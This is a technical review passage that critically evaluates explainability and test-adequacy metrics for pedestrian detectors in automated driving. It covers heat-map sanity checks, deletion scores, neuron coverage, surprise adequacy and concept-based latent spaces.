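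The program SyCAM shows how much a heat-map score can depend on the choice of method. It searches for a way of weighting feature maps that maximizes a score the user chooses. For one chest X-ray, with overlap as the target, it produced a map that matched the labelled region better than those of established methods, without any change to the network. This is useful if the label marks what the network uses. In a safety assessment, though, a supplier could raise the overlap score in the same way without changing the detector. An assessor should therefore require the supplier to fix the heat-map method before computing the scores, and to show separately that the method's maps depend on the network.

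### Does the map depend on the network?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests of whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network had learned nothing that carried over to new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

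Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by a Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither a trained network nor training data. Such a map would trace a pedestrian's outline whatever the perception network had learned, and an engineer could easily mistake its overlap with the pedestrian for evidence about the network.

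Ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test by Adebayo and colleagues, which randomizes a network's layers and compares the old and new maps. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and for the product of gradient and input. People could still make out the bird in these maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so an engineer judging by eye would have missed that the correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps had dropped to zero almost at once.

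These results, mostly from image classifiers, rule out particular methods but not heat maps in general. Occlusion and D-RISE have an advantage because they record how the network actually responds to altered images. Passing the tests is still only weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong regions.

### Measuring faithfulness by deleting pixels

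A faithful map gives high values to the regions that the network relies on. The deletion score tests this by removing the hottest pixels first and recording how the network's response falls. The score is the area under that curve, so lower is better. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the hottest pixels first, so higher is better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) traces both scores to Petsiuk and colleagues (2018). Luque-Cerpa and colleagues use versions that measure the change from the original response, which makes higher values better for both. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which version they come from.

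Neither score requires an outline of the pedestrian or an assumption that the network should rely on the pedestrian. A map with all its heat on the pavement can get an excellent deletion score if removing the pavement makes the detection collapse. This avoids the ambiguity of the overlap scores, but an image with thousands of pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data. The network's response may fall for that reason, regardless of which pixels are gone.

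In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how consistent such scores are. They trained one network to classify small images into ten classes and compared four heat-map methods, with an edge detector as a baseline. They removed pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. A faithful map should do well in both, because the network's response should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are.

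Instead, the rankings of the methods were reversed. The edge detector was among the best when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, although it used no information from the network. They plausibly suggest that this is because an edge detector gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with an average colour removes little that the network needs. The ranking for removing the most relevant pixels first also changed when they filled the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average.

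They also checked whether the scores ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the highest value was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 when the edge detector was left out. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Averaging over many images reduces this noise, and the averages over the 10,000 test images were very precise. But more images can't resolve a reversal between two scores meant to measure the same thing.

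Tomsett and colleagues present their results as examples of what can go wrong, not as a general verdict on saliency scores, but recent work raises similar concerns. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion and deletion ranked attribution methods for segmentation networks differently, and that insertion tended to favour broader maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which concerns breast scans, lists the choices that affect the outcome: the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted or the true class.

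For transformers, *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed 196 image patches in both orders, most important first and least important first, and used the difference between the areas under the two curves as its score. On ImageNet, attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, scored 0.27, compared with 0.34 for a version of relevance propagation and 0.38 for the paper's own method, BiCAM. The gap was wider on a two-class dataset, where the three methods scored 0.15, 0.40 and 0.46 respectively. These results come from image classifiers and don't transfer directly to a detector's cross-attention, but they are a reason to test attention maps before relying on them. The order of removal mattered here too, as a rival method called AGCAM did slightly better than BiCAM on ImageNet when the most important patches were removed first.

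### A deletion test on pedestrians

Florez-Zela's audit is a more direct test for driving. It uses one fixed detector, YOLOv8s, and 300 detected pedestrians from each of two datasets recorded from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD. The score is the area under the deletion curve for *f*, the product of overlap and confidence that D-RISE uses.

The deletion score, for which lower is better, depends on the detector's confidence as well as on how faithful the heat map is. Suppose an engineer removes a quarter of the crop at a time, and the response to one pedestrian goes 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1. The area under this curve is about 0.29. If the response to another pedestrian starts at 0.4 and falls in the same proportions, the area is about 0.14, so the weaker detection gets the better score even though the two maps are equally good. This effect explains much of why the detector's strongest detections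 appeared to have the least faithful explanations in PIE and JAAD. In PIE, the mean deletion score was 0.083 for the third of pedestrians with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. The corresponding scores in JAAD were 0.039 and 0.161.

Florez-Zela found a correlation of 0.76 between the deletion score and the response before any deletion. Dividing the score by this starting response to correct for the link gives unstable results when the response is close to zero, and weak detections matter most for safety. Florez-Zela therefore compared the two datasets, PIE and JAAD, only among pedestrians with similar starting responses. In the three middle groups, deletion scores were still higher on PIE by 0.034 to 0.048, a statistically significant difference in each group, which means that the same detector and heat-map method gave less faithful maps on PIE than on JAAD.

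The size of this effect could change with another detector or another way of removing pixels. The paper also gives two figures for how much of each crop Florez-Zela removed, half in the text and 30% in the list of parameters. Still, a car maker that has validated its heat maps in one city can't assume they are equally faithful in another. Florez-Zela recommends validating them separately for each operating domain and warns against treating the differences as safety margins.

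D-RISE had a mean deletion score of 0.112, much lower than the 0.350 for EigenCAM, a fast method that summarizes a layer's activations without regard to class. D-RISE may well be better, but the comparison is biased in its favour because D-RISE builds its maps the same way the deletion test scores them, by hiding pixels and recording *f*.

Deletion scores are even harder to compare across detectors. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) compared its method with an existing one on 80 images. The score improved from 0.094 to 0.078 on RetinaNet, a convolutional detector, and from 0.0142 to 0.0127 on RT-DETR, a transformer. Scores differ about sixfold between the detectors, far more than between the methods on either detector. This difference may only mean that the transformer's response drops sharply sooner as pixels are removed.

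### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* to methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method from game theory. A method is complete if the values it assigns to all parts of the input add up to the difference between the network's output for that input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each part of the input, the value for a part depends only on its own function.

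These properties can hide what an engineer wants to know, such as whether the output responds to small changes around the actual input. Suppose a network's only input is the brightness of the pavement, with a baseline of 0 and an actual brightness of 1. Completeness requires the value assigned to brightness to equal the change in output, f(1) − f(0). If one network's output climbs steadily from 0 to 0.9, while another's reaches 0.9 at a brightness of 0.5 and then stays flat, both get a value of 0.9. Yet around the actual brightness, only the first network's output changes.

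The theorem generalizes this to any class of networks rich enough to contain such pairs, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet. Suppose someone uses the heat map to decide between two hypotheses about how the network behaves near the given input, for instance that its output does or does not depend on a certain region. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates of correct answers, in the worst case, when the dependence is present and when it is absent. Then

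specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin. A worst-case result leaves open whether networks trained on real data are more benign, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. On image data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, and so were three simpler methods that the theorem does not cover. The experiments asked about single pixels, however, and whole heads or stretches of pavement might be easier.

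Occlusion, D-RISE and Grad-CAM are not complete in general, so the theorem does not apply to them, though this does not prove that they work. The paper's advice is more useful to an engineer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then running the network many times on inputs that differ in the relevant way, such as test images with the pavement edited out. Occlusion is a simple version of this, although a grey patch is a poor substitute for a different pavement.

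### Grouping errors by their heat maps

HUDD, the method of Fahmy and colleagues, takes the test images on which a network made an error and groups them by the similarity of their heat maps, in the hope that the errors in each group share a cause. It does not require anyone to judge whether a heat map highlights the right part of the image.

The program computes the relevance of every unit in each internal layer. One layer of a typical network has 169 positions in each of 256 feature maps, which gives 43,264 numbers per image. The program puts these numbers on a common scale and measures the distance between every pair of images. It then merges the closest images into clusters step by step, chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting would bring little benefit, and selects the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer looks at perhaps five images from each cluster. For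 5,371 errors in 16 clusters, this means inspecting 80 images, or 1.5% of the total.

Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks, most of which observe the driver and none of which detects pedestrians. One cluster for the gaze detector contained images of eyes with barely visible pupils. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the developers had forgotten to give a class. Developers would not identify this kind of gap in a specification from overall accuracy alone.

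For three networks trained on simulated images, Fahmy and colleagues checked the clusters against the simulator's settings. A cluster passed if, in at least one setting known to cause errors, such as head angle, its images varied much less than the other error images and lay close to the values that cause errors. For gaze, 13 of 15 clusters passed, compared with 15 of 17 for head pose and 8 of 14 for closed eyes. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking heat map, because the simulator settings were independent of the maps.

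HUDD also selects new images for retraining, taking those closest to the clusters. Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two alternatives that started from a random selection of the same number of images, and repeated each experiment ten times.

| Network's task | Errors in test set | Clusters | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
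| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

HUDD raised accuracy for facial landmarks by 30 percentage points, but the better alternative raised it by nearly 29. Most of the improvement came from having more images, and HUDD's own advantage ranged from 0.30 to 2.08 points. Even that advantage may be overstated, because HUDD chose the new images using errors in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues then measured accuracy on the same test set. Neither alternative grouped images by their plain activations, so the experiment also can't show how much the heat maps contributed beyond clustering in general. HUDD is better supported as an aid to finding causes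 than as a way to choose training data.

### From one pedestrian to the next

Good heat-map metrics do not establish that a detector recognizes people by their bodies and will therefore find the next person. That inference has several gaps, even when the heat-map method passes the randomization tests, deletion scores on local streets are good, and average interpretation precision is 93%.

The most serious limitation is that an average over D-RISE maps leaves out the people the detector missed, because D-RISE needs a detection to explain. Florez-Zela began with 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each dataset and set the confidence threshold at 0.001 to keep even very weak detections. The detector still had no matching box for 1,614 pedestrians in PIE (27%) and 1,253 in JAAD (21%), so the audit could not include them. Occlusion has a similar limitation, since covering parts of the image can't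 lower a probability that is already near zero.

A heat map also shows which pixels influenced the detector, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If the heat falls on a person's torso, the detector may be recognizing the shape of a body or just a bright jacket. These two kinds of detector would have the same interpretation precision on a sunny day when many people are wearing bright jackets, but very different miss rates on a winter evening.

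Heat outside a pedestrian's body is not always a bad sign. A pedestrian 20 pixels tall carries little information, so the surrounding street may legitimately help the detector find them. Penalizing all use of context could favour a network that misses more pedestrians at a distance. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat low interpretation precision as a reason to test the object in other surroundings, and use those tests to determine whether there is a problem.

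An engineer could test whether interpretation precision predicts how often a network misses people by measuring the precision of a few dozen networks on one set of images and their miss rates on another set from different streets. If networks with higher precision missed fewer people on the second set, even among networks with equal miss rates on the first, the heat maps would provide information that the output metrics do not. Cheng and colleagues proposed their scores without such an experiment and named a validated set of metrics as a goal for later work.

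## What do metrics on feature maps measure?

Heat maps cannot show whether a detector recognizes bodies or bright jackets. Feature maps may help, because each one responds to a particular pattern. Some metrics count the activations that a set of test images produces. Others detect concepts such as "head" in the activations of a trained network, or measure how well a network separates such concepts when its developers built them in.

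### Neuron coverage

Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run, because a bug in a line that never ran cannot show up. This is no help with a neural network, where the same lines of code run for every image. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is a single unit of the network, and it counts as covered if at least one test image pushes its activation above a threshold. For a test set T, a threshold *t* and a network with N neurons,

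NC(T, t) = (number of neurons *n* with f(n, x) > t for at least one image x in T) / N.

In a convolutional layer, engineers often treat a whole feature map as one neuron and use its average activation.

According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), all such scores are based on the idea that tests with higher coverage exercise more of the network's behaviour, so fewer bugs should remain undetected. Computing coverage doesn't require labels, so a network that got every test image wrong could have the same coverage as one that got them all right. Coverage measures how thorough the tests are, and it bears on safety only if tests with higher coverage find more faults.

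It is also unclear how many inputs a high score requires. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images in a standard handwritten-digit dataset covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and adds that faulty behaviour can still appear after coverage is complete. The two coverage results are compatible because coverage depends on the network and the threshold.

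Researchers responded with finer criteria. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) defines them as follows.

| Criterion | What the test images have to cover |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Each of *k* equal sections of a neuron's activation range in training |
| Boundary coverage | Activations below and above that range, for each neuron |
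| Strong activation coverage | Activations above that range only |
| Top-*k* coverage | Each neuron as one of the *k* most active in its layer |

Suppose a neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and an engineer divides this range into five equal sections. Test images with activations of 1, 3 and 3.5 cover two of the five sections, or 40%. Boundary coverage rises when test images push activations outside the training range. Such an image may show a rare and dangerous situation, or it may be nonsense that no camera would record.

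### Pairs of neurons

Cheng and colleagues (2018) objected that a single neuron's activation usually has little to do with the network's final result. They proposed counting combinations instead. Treat each neuron in a layer as either on or off, and list every possible on-off pattern for every group of *k* neurons. Their *k*-activation metric is the share of these cells that the test images fill. For a layer with *c* neurons, the number of cells is

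C(c, k) · 2ᵏ,

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* neurons out of *c*.

A layer with four neurons has six pairs, and each pair has four patterns (both off, both on, and two with one on), which makes 24 cells. Suppose one image switches on the first two neurons and another switches on the last two. Plain neuron coverage is then 100%, because each neuron has been on once. But each image fills only one cell per pair, so together they fill 12 of the 24 cells, or 50%. Five well-chosen images could fill all 24 cells, but would leave untested 11 of the 16 possible patterns of all four neurons.

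The metric uses pairs of neurons because nobody could test every activation pattern in a layer. A layer with 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ patterns, but its pairs have only 130,560 on/off combinations in total.

Any test set also scores at least 25% on this metric, because a single image fills one of the four cells for every pair. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) reports the pair metric for a detector of pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. In a layer with 255 feature maps, each averaged over the image, 40 images filled 32,893 of 129,540 cells (25.39%) and 509 images filled 33,149 (25.58%).

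A single image fills 32,385 of those cells. The other 39 images added just 508, which is possible only if exactly two of the 255 neurons ever switched between on and off. With 509 images, the figure implies that three did. Tunnel images look alike, and averaging a map over the whole image probably hides most of the remaining differences. Whatever the cause, the score contains almost no information about how varied the images were.

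In a second project, on eye disease, the same metric varied widely during training although the images stayed the same. For images with signs of disease, pair coverage was 36% early in training, 64% at a later checkpoint and 34% in the selected network. Coverage therefore depends on the network as well as on the tests.

Sahu and colleagues took the low final coverage as a sign that the network was larger than necessary. After the developers removed 74% of its channels, overall accuracy barely changed, from 77.0% to 76.9%. But accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, a loss that was not visible in the overall figure because healthy eyes were far more numerous. The feature maps were useful for reducing computing time, but detecting this loss required an ordinary output metric for the critical class.

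### A toolbox for the safety argument

*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) is an open-source toolbox that includes these metrics and assigns each to a phase of development. Audi used a proprietary version to assess a component for automated motorway driving. Most of the tools do not depend on activations.

| Tool | What it checks | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Whether the images include every pair of conditions, such as night and a wet road | Descriptions of the images |
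| Interpretation precision, occlusion sensitivity | Which regions matter to a detection | Probabilities after covering parts of the image |
| Activation-pattern metric | Whether similar images activate similar numbers of neurons | Activations |
| Neuron coverage by pairs or larger groups | How many on-off patterns the tests produce | Activations |
| Perturbation loss | How far confidence falls under noise, haze or snow | Probabilities |
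| Formal verification | Whether a forbidden output is possible within a range of inputs | The network's weights |
| Runtime monitor | Whether an activation pattern also occurred in training | Activations |

Scenario coverage applies the pair metric's arithmetic to conditions that people can name. With three kinds of weather, day or night, two lanes, three kinds of curve, and a dry or wet surface, there are 72 full combinations and 57 pairs. Six photographs of one motorway covered 32 of the 57 pairs, and the tool proposed a seventh scene that would cover seven more. An engineer can go out and record a chosen combination of conditions, such as a cloudy night on a dry right-hand bend, but nobody knows how to record a scene that turns one chosen neuron on and another off.

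The activation-pattern metric groups images of the same scenario by how many neurons they activate in a chosen layer. Its score is the share of images outside the largest group and its two neighbours. If 120 of 200 images of a clear motorway fall into the largest group and 50 into its neighbours, the remaining 30 give a score of 15%, and an engineer should find out what is unusual about them. The metric uses only the number of active neurons, so two images that activate completely different sets of 40 neurons fall into the same group.

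### Surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, criticized coverage because it gives little information about individual images and doesn't record how far an activation lies outside the range seen in training. They instead compared each new image's activation trace, the list of activations it produces, with the traces from the training data. An image is surprising if its trace is unlike those from training.

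One version estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one. If f̂(x) is this estimated density, the surprise is

LSA(x) = −log f̂(x),

so an image in a sparse region gets a high value. The other version compares two distances:

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b.

Here dist_a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. If the network classifies an image as a pedestrian, the nearest pedestrian trace is 3 units away, and that trace is 6 units from the nearest trace of another class, the surprise is 3/6 = 0.5. If the first distance were 9, the surprise would be 9/6 = 1.5, a sign that the image is unusual for a pedestrian. The ratio is defined only for networks that predict classes, so it does not suit one that outputs a steering angle.

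To score a whole test set, the engineer divides the range from zero to an upper limit into equal buckets and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one image. The three researchers want tests to include both familiar and unfamiliar images. They use the upper limit to exclude absurd ones, but have no rule for where to set it.

Surprise separated ordinary images from adversarial ones perfectly on handwritten digits and nearly perfectly on small colour photographs. Retraining on adversarial images with a wide range of surprise values also raised accuracy on such images by up to 77.5%. Both results concern deliberately manipulated images, but natural errors matter most for a pedestrian detector. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) listed the relationship between surprise and natural errors as a question for future work.

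### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether higher neuron coverage makes tests better. They took existing algorithms that alter images until a network makes a mistake and added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage. In most configurations, the new versions exposed fewer errors than the originals. The images also looked less natural, and the network's wrong answers were concentrated on fewer classes.

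*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for why earlier work on coverage had seemed so promising. Test generators that aimed for high coverage were also searching for adversarial examples, which are present almost everywhere in the finely divided space of activations, whereas natural images are very sparse there. This search probably found the faults that were credited to coverage.

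Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested whether networks improve when developers retrain them on images that raise coverage. They found that quality did not rise with coverage. Yang and colleagues repeated and extended this work with nine networks on four datasets. They sorted the generated images into those that raised coverage and those that left it unchanged, retrained networks on each kind, and found no significant difference in quality. This result removes the main reason to prefer images that raise coverage, though it does not prove that the difference is zero.

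One of their results is more favourable to the coverage-driven tools. These tools found fewer faults than attacks that follow the network's gradients, but retraining on the gradient attacks did not repair the faults that the coverage-driven tools found. Yan and colleagues had suspected this was because the coverage-driven tool could also rotate and blur images, but when Yang and colleagues restricted it to changing pixel values, retraining still did not repair the faults. This is a reason to use several kinds of test generator, but not to treat the coverage score as a measure of test quality.

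All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and most of the faults are adversarial examples, so a pedestrian detector might behave differently. But based on these studies, a car maker has no good reason to assume that raising neuron coverage from 80% to 95% makes undiscovered misses less likely.

### Attempts to repair coverage

Supporters of coverage have mostly responded with new criteria. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) focus on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions and report that the resulting score reflects a test set's semantic diversity. Focusing on these neurons answers the objection that most individual neurons hardly affect the result.

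Another proposal, Neural Coverage (NLC), drops the thresholds and measures how widely activations vary and how they vary together. It averages the absolute covariances between all neurons in a layer, then sums these averages across layers. Its developers reported better results than with earlier criteria. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) identified the basic flaw that adding tests can lower the score. If two images give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with activations of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the test set still includes the first two.

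NLC deals with this by ignoring any image that does not raise the score, so the result depends on the order of the images. With 5 and −5 first, all four images count and the value is 62.5, but with 10 and −10 first, the other two are ignored and the value stays at 100. In experiments, the order made a difference of up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so an engineer can't tell when testing is complete. Two of these critics, Kim and Yoo, have a stake in a rival criterion, surprise adequacy, which they had proposed, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

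They also dispute the evidence for NLC. Its developers assumed that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage, then judged criteria by whether they ranked test sets in that order. A criterion can pass this check without finding any faults. Input Domain Coverage is the only criterion in the survey by Kim and colleagues (2026) that they describe as strongly correlated with fault detection. It uses a separate network to describe the input images and needs no activations from the network under test.

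*Neural Criticality* (Diviš and Hrúz, 2021) measures a filter's criticality by setting its weights to zero, running the network again, and recording how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. If confidence in "mountain bike" drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the filter's criticality is 0.2. If the network then predicts a wrong class, the value exceeds 1, up to a maximum of 2. The paper tested four image classifiers on 150 images from each of two classes. Removing a single filter could change the predicted class in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, whereas VGG16 and ResNet50V2 remained stable even without their most critical filters.

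Removing a filter gives firmer evidence than a coverage score because it shows how the filter affects the output. But a network in a car does not normally lose filters, so the test fits a hardware fault, the subject of ISO 26262, better than a working network that fails to recognize an unusual pedestrian. Removing critical filters also generally did not restore accuracy on adversarial images, although Diviš and Hrúz had suspected that these filters let such images succeed.

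### Finding heads and legs in a trained network

None of these scores can show whether a network is responding to a body or a bright jacket, because they don't identify the concepts that neurons represent. Concept embedding analysis tries to identify them using images in which people have labelled concepts, such as the outlines of heads and legs. It leaves the trained network unchanged.

Network Dissection examines one feature map at a time. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, marks the places with the highest activations, and compares them with the labelled concept over the whole dataset:

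IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

Mₖ(x) is the marked area of feature map *k* in image *x*, and L_c(x) is the area labelled as concept *c*. If the marked areas total 500 pixels, the areas labelled as heads total 400, and 300 pixels belong to both, the overlap divided by the union is 300/600 = 0.5. One could then call this map an imperfect head detector.

A network may also spread "head" over many feature maps, none of which matches heads well alone. Net2Vec therefore learns a weight for each map and adds them up:

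M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(x)),

where Aₖ(x) is feature map *k* and σ turns each sum into a value between 0 and 1. The weights form a vector that represents the concept in the layer's latent space. The better the combined map matches the labelled heads in new images, the more clearly the layer encodes "head".

A good match shows that the information is present, not that the detector uses it. A layer could encode legs perfectly while the later layers ignored them. Concept activation vectors address this. An engineer collects images with and without legs, trains a simple linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and takes the direction *v* that points towards "legs". The sensitivity of the network's score *h* for "pedestrian" is

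S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) stands for the activations of image *x*. If S is positive, a small step towards "legs" raises the pedestrian score. The metric is the share of pedestrian images for which this holds, say 80 out of 100. Because a meaningless direction can also score well by luck, the engineer has to repeat the procedure with randomly chosen images and check that "legs" does better. Even then the result describes only small changes, and a person whose legs are behind a van is not a small change.

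Schwalbe and colleagues combined concept vectors with logical rules to check detectors that developers had already trained. A rule might require that a head always belongs to a detected person. Since neither the head nor the person is certain, the truth of the rule is a number between 0 and 1. In one common version of such fuzzy logic, the truth of "if head, then person" is

min(1, 1 − h + p).

If the feature maps indicate a head with strength *h* = 0.9 and the detector's confidence in a person there is *p* = 0.3, the rule has a truth value of 0.4. A low value can reveal a person whom the detector missed even though its feature maps contained the evidence, which heat maps of detections cannot do. In the team's experiments, breaches of such rules pointed to some detection errors. However, a breach can also come from a mistake in the concept vector, and if the feature maps contain no trace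 of a missed person, the rule is not breached.

### Building the concepts in

Feifel argues that developers should not have to search for concepts after training. He changed the network and its training to give the latent space a known structure from the start.

Feifel's first version learned four prototypes, which are typical points in the latent space, and the training did not specify what they should represent. To decide whether a position in the image is the centre of a pedestrian, the network compares its activations with the prototypes. On Cityscapes, his ghost-detection miss measure for clearly visible people fell from 1.16% to 0.16% in the foreground but rose from 3.07% to 3.66% in the background. The foreground figure needs the same caution as HRNet's 0.13%, because it also depends on how the software handles a miss rate of zero. When Feifel looked at the pedestrians closest to each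 prototype, he found it hard to see what distinguished the prototypes.

The next version has named concepts: head, torso, arm and leg. Besides predicting boxes, the network labels each position as one of these body parts or as background. It learns one vector per body part, and a position counts as "head" if its activations are close enough to the head vector. Extra terms in the training loss pull head positions towards that vector and push background positions away. The baseline also predicts boxes and body parts, but uses an ordinary softmax without the extra loss terms.

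One of Feifel's two measures of the result is segmentation quality, an output metric. It is the intersection over union of predicted and labelled body parts among a chosen group of pedestrians, averaged over the parts. For the clearly visible foreground, the baseline averages 90.00% with one feature extractor, although its four body parts average 87.5%. The average may also include a fifth class, background, with a near-perfect score, which would explain the difference.

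Cluster quality is the internal metric. It adapts the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of whether points lie closer to their own group than to others. For the head, let a₉₉ be the distance from the head vector within which 99% of head positions lie, and let b₁ be the distance within which only 1% of background positions lie. Then

CQ₀.₉₉ = (b₁ − a₉₉) / max(a₉₉, b₁).

If a₉₉ is 0.09 and b₁ is 1, the score is 0.91 and heads and background are far apart. If a₉₉ is 0.5 and b₁ is 0.4, the two overlap and the score is −0.2. Feifel prints the numerator as a₉₉ − b₁, which would give well-separated clusters a negative score. This must be a mistake, because his formula for the mean over all body parts has the order used here, and he describes 1 as perfect separation.

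He trained and tested the networks on SynPeDS, a set of synthetic street images, with these results:

| Measure | Baseline | Concept-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette coefficient (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Mean cluster quality, 99th percentile (higher is better) | −0.19 | 0.91 |
| Mean cluster quality, 50th percentile (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Foreground segmentation quality, MDLA | 90.00% | 90.96% |
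| Foreground segmentation quality, HRNet | 90.35% | 89.78% |
| Foreground ghost-detection miss measure, MDLA (lower is better) | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| Foreground ghost-detection miss measure, HRNet (lower is better) | 3.24% | 3.38% |

The reported cluster scores do not match the printed formula. Moving from the 50th to the 99th percentile uses a larger distance for the body part and a smaller one for the background, so the score can only fall or stay the same. The baseline's score does fall, from 0.52 to −0.19, but the concept-based network's rises from 0.85 to 0.91, which is impossible under the formula even with the sign corrected. On real images, Feifel reports 0.82, 0.87 and 0.69 for the 99th, 95th and 50th percentiles. Any relabelling of the columns that put these in a possible order would put the baseline's scores in an impossible one. The software must therefore have computed something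 else. The silhouette coefficient still supports the general finding that the clusters became more distinct, but the exact values are not reliable enough to set a pass mark.

### What a good cluster score is worth

The training loss rewards the network for placing heads near the head vector and background far from it, and cluster quality measures whether it has done so. A high score therefore shows that training worked as intended. Feifel regards this as a strength because the developers state in advance what structure the latent space should have and then check it, whereas for an ordinary network they can only guess how any structure came about. This is a fair argument for traceability, but it does not show that the structure makes the detector safer.

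Feifel also applied a significance test, which showed that for all four body parts, positions the network labelled correctly lie closer to their concept vectors than background positions do. But the network assigns a position to a body part because it lies close to that part's vector. Selecting correctly labelled positions therefore meant selecting close ones, which almost guaranteed the result.

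The segmentation results show that a low cluster score need not mean worse performance. The baseline has a cluster score of −0.19 but recognizes body parts about as well as the concept-based network. Its softmax layer can evidently separate heads from background without all heads being clustered around one point. A low score in such a network therefore indicates a differently shaped latent space rather than confusion between heads and background.

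The link to missed pedestrians is just as weak. With MDLA as the feature extractor, the miss measure for the foreground improved by a tenth, but with HRNet it got slightly worse. The comparison also depends on the operating point. At 0.1 ghost detections per image, the concept-based network missed 2.06% of clearly visible foreground pedestrians, compared with 2.26% for the baseline. At one false positive of any kind per image, it missed 1.92%, compared with 1.73% for the baseline. Differences this small could come from the randomness of training, and two pairs of networks are too few to estimate a correlation. They do show that raising the cluster score from −0.19 to 0.91 does not guarantee fewer misses. The results better support Feifel's more modest conclusion that interpretability need not reduce performance.

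The best evidence for a benefit comes from tests under distribution shift. Feifel trained networks only on synthetic images and tested them on real street images from Cityscapes. The concept-based network had a foreground miss measure of 9.98%, compared with 11.74% for the baseline, and a segmentation quality of 60.07%, compared with 47.88%. Body parts look more alike in synthetic and real images than whole street scenes do, so training on named parts plausibly helps. But the comparison does not isolate the cause, and Feifel gives no cluster score for the baseline on real images. Training the same network at different strengths of the clustering terms would show whether tighter clusters lead to fewer misses.

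He then adapted the concept-based network with unlabelled real images. Its miss measure fell to 3.09% and its 99th-percentile cluster score rose from 0.82 to 0.87, so here the two improved together. A baseline trained on labelled Cityscapes images still had a far lower miss measure, at 0.24%.

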